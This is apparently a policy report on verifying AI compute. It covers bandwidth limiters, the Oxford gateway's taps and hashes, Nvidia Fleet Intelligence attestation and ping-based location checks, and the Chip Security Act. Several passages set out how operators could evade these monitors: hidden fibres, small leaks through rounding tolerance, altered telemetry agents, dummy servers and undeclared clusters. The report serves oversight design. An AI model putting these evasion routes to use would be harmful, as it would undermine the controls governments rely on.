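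The old chips would lose their share only because others had joined them. Accelerators generally last for several years. If 5 per cent failed each year, the 40 million H100-equivalents of late 2026 would still amount to 36 million two years later. A developer would need only a tiny fraction of them for a large training run. With the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform

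100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

Even an update that reached 99 per cent of existing capacity would leave out 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four clusters of 100,000. A cluster of that size would use a quarter of 1 per cent of the current stock, but it was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A training run on one could use more than half of the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run.

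The chips without the update may be scattered among thousands of small owners. To use them together, somebody would have to buy and gather them, or link them less efficiently through low-communication training. A stock of 100,000 chips held by one uncooperative owner is therefore a greater concern than the same number spread across universities and small companies. The percentage of chips with the update is a poor measure of success unless the regulator also knows who holds the rest.

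How much the old chips matter depends on the rule's purpose. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year for two more years, the largest would use around 10^28 operations, and 3 × 10^26 would be only 2 or 3 per cent of that. A government concerned solely with the most capable models could then pay less attention to old hardware. Old chips would still matter under a fixed threshold, because a cluster that can reach it now will be able to do so for as long as its chips work. For example, about 3,200 H100s can reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

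Delay also matters because the stock of chips is growing quickly. If capacity continued to multiply by 2.6 each year and manufacturers took 18 months to produce chips with a better-protected check, the stock without one would grow from 40 million to almost 170 million H100-equivalents. About three-quarters of that capacity has not yet been sold. Loading even a modest firmware check at the factory during those 18 months could therefore cover about three times as much computing power as persuading every present owner to install an update.

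## Monitoring equipment for chips that cannot be updated

If owners will not install new firmware, or the chipmaker never writes it, a verifier can monitor the chip's connections instead. Monitoring equipment on the cables does not need the chipmaker's signing key and could work with both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Two projects from 2026 take this approach. The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single server tray, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published this design in April, and it has not been built.

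### A bandwidth limit at the server tray

A tray is a flat server that slides into a rack and holds a few accelerators with their host processors and network connections. Amodo's limiter uses data processing units (DPUs), which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes as programmable network processors that sit between the network card and the host. A DPU has its own processor cores, memory and encryption circuits. AMD's *Architecture Matters* reports that cloud companies already use DPUs to separate and meter customers' traffic. Limiting traffic is a similar task.

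A DPU runs its own software on its own processor, unlike the monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, which ran on the prover's hosts. If the verifier controlled that software, the host's administrator could not simply switch off the limit. The limiter would need to record only how many bytes pass, when and in which direction, so the operator could encrypt everything it sends.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard Amodo's success as further support for interconnect limits, but they give no measurements from the prototype. They do not say how closely the device kept to its limit or whether anyone tried to defeat it. A DPU has its own firmware and sits in the owner's building, so it needs the same protection against altered software and physical tampering as a chip-based check.

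Limits on individual trays also add up across a rack. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has 18 compute trays, so if each tray could send 1 megabyte per second, the rack could send 18. Serving DeepSeek-R1 on a rack of that size takes an estimated 1.4 megabytes per second. At 18 megabytes per second, a compressed update for the same model would leave the rack in about 17 minutes, instead of the five hours it would take at 1 megabyte per second. A regulator would therefore have to set one allowance for the rack and divide it among the trays. The limiter would also not cover NVLink traffic inside the rack, and neither would a cap built into a network card.

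Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes combining a limit on each pod with new load balancers, the devices that distribute incoming requests. Both parties would agree on the design of the load balancers, which would assign requests to pods at random. This would presumably make it harder for an operator to disguise a model update as a customer's request and send it to a chosen pod.

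### How network taps work

A network tap copies the traffic on a link while letting the original continue to its destination. Cankaya distinguishes passive taps from active ones in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. On optical fibre, a passive tap is a splitter that diverts some of the light into a second fibre, so its only effect on the main link is to weaken the signal. An active tap receives the data and retransmits them, so it can change their timing or rewrite parts of them.

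No passive tap exists for copper cables, which carry most high-speed traffic within a rack. Tapping them would require either modifying the switch chip, which only its manufacturer can do, or inserting a signal repeater into the cable. Current repeaters add about 60 billionths of a second each time data pass through one, a significant delay for chips that exchange data constantly. Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture copper taps would take at least a year.

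Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west. All north-south traffic must cross the edge of the building, usually on a few fibres. East-west traffic is much heavier and often stays within one part of the network. Taps on the links between racks would record gradients sent over those links but miss any exchange within a rack.

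A bandwidth limit cannot distinguish a megabyte of answers sent to customers from a megabyte of compressed gradients. A tap copies the content, so a verifier can later determine which was sent. To protect the prover's secrets, the tap would normally give the verifier only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data or feasibly find different data that match it.

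The prover keeps the original data. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the data behind them to a separate group of computers. These computers confirm that the data match the hash, then run the declared model on the same prompts and compare the answers. If a fraction f of the records came from undeclared work and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

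1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one record in 1,000 is undeclared, checking 5,000 records at random would give a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared record. A small number of computers can therefore check the work of a much larger number. But the method finds undeclared work only if that work sends data through a tap.

Amodo tested whether ordinary equipment could calculate hashes quickly enough for a link of 400 gigabits per second. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when the data arrived in units of at least 1,500 bytes, which Amodo considers realistic, but not in the smallest units that Ethernet allows. Neither the processor cores nor the encryption circuits of an Nvidia BlueField-3 DPU were fast enough. The encryption circuits levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because every unit of data had to cross the DPU's memory twice.

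Amodo Design concluded that DPUs were not viable for hashing, and that a server on every link would probably be unacceptable in a scheme covering more than 10,000 links. It expects some schemes to need FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. These findings about hashing are not evidence against Amodo's bandwidth limiter, which only has to count bytes.

### The Oxford gateway

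Cankaya and colleagues call their equipment a Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on the north-south links, between the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic and the internal network that leads to the accelerators. An answer on its way to a customer would go through these steps:

1. The answer leaves the server as a series of packets and reaches the gateway.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites any packet labels in which the prover could hide a message. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
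3. A hash processor calculates one hash for each group of packets, using their contents but not their labels.
4. The hash travels to the verifier over a dedicated fibre, and both parties record the time.
5. The prover stores the contents for as long as the agreement requires.

If the servers also encrypt their traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the prover has to keep the keys.

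Storing this much data looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. A common format for chatbot answers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of text, so the cluster would send out

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second.

The prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year on hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store another 200 petabytes if every packet had its own hash. These figures are deliberately pessimistic. Hashing packets in larger groups and compressing the stored text could reduce them by orders of magnitude.

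Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at that speed, and companies sell the splitters and FPGAs. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration device in a few months.

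The gateway's position seriously limits its use for detecting clusters, because it records nothing that passes between chips inside the building. A cluster of 32,000 chips could train a forbidden model without sending any data through the gateway. The design aims to stop the operator from getting the trained model out, and a model that nobody can retrieve or openly use is worth much less. To detect the training itself, a verifier would need east-west taps or a limit inside the data centre.

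Some information could still leak out. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the checking computers have to tolerate small discrepancies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that every GPU is serving customers, so diverting chips to hidden training would slow the leak. Making inference exactly repeatable would nearly stop it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software intended to do this with little loss of speed. An operator could also send information by faking hardware failures, but only about a kilobit a day.

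### Why the two parties need not trust the same chip

A mechanism inside an AI chip requires both parties to trust that chip, which is difficult if they are rival governments. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. For instance, an attacker could sabotage a chip through tiny changes to its materials, and nobody could repair the flaw after installation.

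In the Oxford design, each party trusts only its own processors and monitors the other's. The verifier relies on the hash processor, which the prover might suspect of leaking secrets. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Since the prover has the original data, it can recalculate every hash and spot anything extra. The hashes also pass through a timing device controlled by the prover, so the hash processor cannot signal through small delays. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

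The active warden overwrites the packet labels with random numbers. A party that chose those numbers could hide messages in them, so the two parties generate them jointly. Each commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and a simple calculation combines them, so that neither can control the result.

Both parties must trust a set of passive optical parts, which have no software and which either party can examine. Examining them is much easier than proving that a processor with billions of transistors contains no hidden flaw. But the computers that rerun the work also contain complex processors, and they handle the prover's prompts, answers and models. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of these computers to other work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes keeping the computers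 in the prover's facility and having each party's equipment check the other's results.

Hashes can also reveal secrets if they cover too little data. A language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a verifier could calculate the hash of every possible one-token packet and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many packets together, for example 100 at a time.

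### Hidden links and inspections

This monitoring depends on data having no other route out. A single unrecorded fibre carrying 400 gigabits per second could transfer the 1.34 terabytes of DeepSeek-R1's parameters in 27 seconds. An operator might also use a spare network port, a management network or disks carried out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and even heat as possible channels. These would probably be too slow to move gradients, but they could still carry short messages, such as a few answers from a hidden model.

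Installing the monitoring equipment requires a physical inspection. Inspectors have to trace the cables, confirm that each one passes through a tap or limiter, and look for unlisted connections. Seals, cameras or guards then have to keep the arrangement intact. Repairs make this harder because each one is an opportunity to add an unlisted connection. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, staff at a site with 100,000 of them would replace about 14 a day.

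The work is manageable at the edge of a building, where there are few fibres. A limit on every tray would involve 25,000 trays at the same site, each holding four GPUs. Inspectors could instead open a random sample. A hidden run on 32,000 chips would span about 444 racks of 72 chips, and the operator would need to alter at least one tray in each rack. Opening 250 trays at random would give inspectors about a 99 per cent chance of finding an altered one, if they recognised the alteration and the operator could not reverse it before they arrived.

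Inspection methods seem less advanced than the technology for checking the work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a status review by Amodo found significant progress on algorithms for rerunning work. The review rated physical security, audits and assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track".

Amodo Design is also studying memory wipes, which could make small leaks less useful. Its paper *Memory Wipes* describes how the verifier sends the prover enough random numbers to fill its memory and later asks for them back. The prover can return them all only if it has overwritten what was there before. A hidden training run gradually builds up changes to a model, and a wipe would erase any changes the operator had not already sent elsewhere.

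At 1 megabyte per second, a pod could save 86 gigabytes a day, or about 6 per cent of an uncompressed update for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size. A compressed update would fit, but the pod would lose the smaller changes that compression holds back for later rounds. Amodo wants a wipe to take only minutes, and acknowledges that a small part of the memory may be unwipeable.

### Cost per node

Cankaya estimates that north-south taps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of a data centre, and optical east-west taps between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, counting only the price of the chips, these shares give the following amounts:

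| Equipment | Whole site | Per node of eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| North-south taps | Under $300,000 | Under $24 |
| East-west optical taps | $6–45 million | $480–3,600 |

The true amounts would be somewhat higher, because the estimates are shares of the whole data centre's cost. They also exclude inspectors, storage and the computers that rerun the work. Cankaya expects operators to introduce these taps in stages and record a random sample of east-west traffic, because of its volume. DPU-based limiters might cost little at sites that already have suitable DPUs, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no price for Amodo's version.

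The equipment would probably cost most commercial owners less than the disruption of installing it. They might also object to storing a year of customers' conversations, some of which they would otherwise delete.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

Boundary equipment could monitor older chips without a firmware update, including models that their manufacturers no longer support, but only in data centres that the verifier knows about and whose owners let inspectors in. Under a treaty, these data centres could account for most of the world's AI computing power, because so few companies hold it.

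Taps are much less useful to an export authority looking for smuggled chips, because nobody can fit one in a building they have not found. Cankaya and colleagues say explicitly that their design does not cover undeclared chips. A government could therefore accept taps at every data centre it had declared and train a forbidden model at an undeclared site.

A declared site could assist a hidden one by generating the answers for reinforcement learning while a small hidden cluster updated the model. The updated parameters could reach the declared site disguised as customers' uploads, since the Oxford gateway does not restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic. Rerunning a sample of the answers would probably show that they came from an undeclared model. A bandwidth limit alone would not detect this if the operator kept the traffic below the limit.

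## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Inspectors can fit a tap or a limiter only in a data centre they know about, so an export authority first needs to locate the chips. By December 2026, Nvidia was running a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence that can help with this, and the US Congress was considering an anti-smuggling bill, the Chip Security Act. Both deal with the identity and location of individual chips, and neither limits or checks how many chips work together.

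### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It is free, and operators ordinarily use it to keep an inventory of their GPUs and to find overheating chips, failing links and idle machines.

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error codes. It also records the server's processor, disk and network use, and monitors its drivers and InfiniBand equipment. Nvidia's introduction to the service also lists NVLink. The agent uses less than 1 per cent of the host processor's time and cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia publishes its source code so that operators can see what it collects.

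The readings go to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can view them for the whole fleet, one site or a single node. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures. The agent can save its readings to local files or send them to other compatible servers, so a regulator could in principle receive them directly, though Nvidia has announced no such arrangement.

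### How it checks a GPU's firmware

The service also uses attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware:

1. While the GPU is running, the agent asks it for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia's root of trust vouches for.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
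4. That service compares them with reference values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can run the agent but not this check. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, the check also works only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts links between GPUs.

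Nvidia describes signatures for the firmware measurements but not for the other readings. The agent's code is public and runs on a host the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could run an altered copy that reported false network traffic. The GPU would still pass its firmware check, because its firmware would be genuine.

### How it estimates location

Nvidia's introduction does not explain how the service locates GPU. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and latency, the time that messages take to travel. The best-known technique of this kind is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives after t seconds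 gives a maximum distance:

distance in kilometres ≤ 200,000 × t / 2.

If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in a Chinese data centre. An operator could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem further away. To make a distant chip seem close, somebody would have to extract its secret key and use it in a machine near the server.

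That protection depends on the GPU itself signing the reply. If the agent answers instead, the test locates a computer running the agent, which may not contain the GPU. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

Voltgrid News also reports an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the technique is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the chip or the network reduce accuracy. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

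### The requirement for foreign cloud providers

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the service was largely voluntary until late 2026. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. The company said it would also continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips were where they should be.

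The announcement did not include a start date, a list of the chips covered or the consequences for a provider that refused. It also left unclear whether the bureau would see any data outside an audit. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds or to foreign companies and governments that run chips for their own use. A smuggler's customer is unlikely to enrol, although an audit might reveal that chips sold to a neocloud had gone missing.

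3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to switch off GPUs that turned up in China, though its data might help the company work out how they got there.

Location data also doesn't identify who is using a chip. Nvidia said it would apply the US government's new remote-access rules worldwide. Under these rules, which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. A data centre in Malaysia could keep every GPU at its recorded location and still rent thousands of them to a Chinese developer. To enforce the rules, officials would need to know which customer was using the chips and how much computing power that customer received. That information is much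 closer than location data to what a check on clustering would need.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

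Each revision loosened the central requirement. The 2025 versions come from texts published by the US Congress and the US House of Representatives (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version. The June 2026 version comes from the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill.

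| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that implement location verification |
| August 2025 | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| March 2026 | 1 year | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
| June 2026 | 1 year | The same, as far as it is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations |

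Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Commerce Department adds. Under the June text, the department would study the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year.

The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that a chip might need no new software. The department could accept regular on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. It could also require ping-based location verification or approve another method, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American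 competitiveness.

Rehman, who wants a stricter law but has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A dummy server could not produce a genuine GPU's signature, so attestation would be a useful addition to a visit.

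Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. The Commerce Department would have two years from enactment to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and up to two more to require them. The stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030, if at all.

The Act could still reach some chips sold before then, because it would cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as new exports. The June text would not direct the department to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so any mechanism added to older chips would probably be software. However, Fleet Intelligence currently offers no attestation to support a location claim for H100s.

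### The bill's progress in Congress

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding several bills on chip exports to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

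A senior House Republican released the text of a final defence bill of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The requirements were therefore close to becoming law but not yet in force, and their final wording may differ from the June text.

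The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and, through the MATCH Act, press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These measures concern who may buy or use chips and equipment, and do not limit the size of a cluster.

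### What a check on clustering would need

Fleet Intelligence already counts the enrolled GPUs at each site. If every chip at a site is enrolled, this number gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could do. The count does not show whether the chips are working on one job or on hundreds.

To group chips by job, Nvidia would need to know which ones exchange data. Its management library can already report which NVLink cluster a GPU belongs to, so adding this to the agent's readings would probably be easy. That would not cover the links between racks. The agent records each server's total network use but not which servers it communicates with, so Nvidia would also need records from switches or from the software that sets up communication between GPUs.

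Alternatively, the service could match GPUs by the timing of their training steps. It receives readings from many sites, so it is much better placed to do this than any single chip. However, no published test has shown that the method works across thousands of servers.

Reliable enforcement would also require every chip to be enrolled and its readings to be protected from tampering. A location check may need only a signed reply from the chip, but counting traffic would need secure meters or equipment outside the operator's control.

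Fleet Intelligence's attestation may be more useful than its telemetry. If Nvidia wrote firmware that limited cluster size, the daily check could confirm that each enrolled GPU was running it. This would show the verifier if an owner had refused the update, but would not stop the owner from refusing.

The Chip Security Act would need changes too. Under the June text, the test is whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. The text sets no maximum cluster size and no procedure for authorising larger clusters. The provision closest to clustering is in the later assessments, in which the Commerce Department would examine methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The department could perhaps study a clustering check under that heading, but it would need a rule defining which clusters were unauthorised.

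Several exclusions would make such a check harder to build under the Act. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where most AI computing power is located, or to switch chips that mainly route network traffic. Under the June text, nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability. A check that only reported a cluster's size might be compatible with that clause, but a cap that slowed the links between chips would be much harder to reconcile with it.

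### Whether the tracking rules are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In November, however, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately confirmed they could implement the measures. Foster said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

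Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's later announcement makes it more credible. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company said that it would require customers to use a tool that verifies location. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically impossible, at least on recent chips.

The association's word "untested" is more defensible. Nvidia's service covers about 100,000 GPUs whose operators mostly chose to use it, and no public test shows how well it would detect deception by an owner. A mandate would also cover companies that have not yet built such a tool. The bill's sponsors have partly answered this concern by allowing audits and company statements in place of pings and limiting the first requirements to techniques already feasible. Audits are clearly feasible, but they may be expensive and, as the dummy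 servers suggest, easier to cheat.

Supporters think an imperfect check would still be an improvement. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argued that it would make export controls more effective and advanced American chips harder for China to obtain. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military. A check that raised the cost of smuggling could be worthwhile for this purpose even if a skilled state could defeat it.

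### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia set out its main public objection in August 2025, after some policymakers and commentators suggested that exported chips should contain kill switches. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said that none of its products had kill switches or backdoors, and that none ever should. It argued that these features would give hackers a way into the chips and create other vulnerabilities.

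The argument against remote shutdown is strong, because anyone who stole the key used to sign shutdown commands could disable data centres around the world. Adjustable caps carry a similar risk.

The objection is much weaker against Fleet Intelligence, which has public code, needs the owner to install it and only reads data. The bill's sponsors also addressed the objection in the June text, which says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. As worded, the clause does not oblige the department to require these features, but it does not clearly forbid the department from doing so later, so a customer who distrusts the US government may not find it very reassuring.

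According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further than the present bill by introducing legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Depending on how the government enforced them, these licences could resemble those Petrie proposed, which would indirectly limit the size of a cluster. Nvidia's objection would apply most strongly to such licences, because withholding one would have the same effect as a kill switch.

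### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

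The episode supports the Semiconductor Industry Association's earlier warning that foreign customers would avoid chips they suspected of serving the US government. The Chip Security Act was only a proposal at the time, and suspicion alone caused trouble for Nvidia. But the Chinese government also wants companies to buy domestic chips, so security concerns may not have been its only reason for acting. Customers in countries without a comparable alternative to Nvidia may react less strongly.

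Supporters of the bill can reply that its main purpose is to find chips that should not be in China at all, so Chinese buyers' preferences matter little. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could also recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which could benefit exporters. CNAS proposed a similar bargain in 2024.

This reply does not work as well for clustering. A location check is of little use on a chip sold lawfully to a company in China, but a limit on cluster size would be intended for such sales, as it was in the 2023 US request. The Chinese buyer would have to accept a mechanism that enforced a foreign government's rules on how it used its own chips. The H20 dispute suggests that many such buyers would refuse, or that their government would tell them to, unless they could examine the mechanism themselves.
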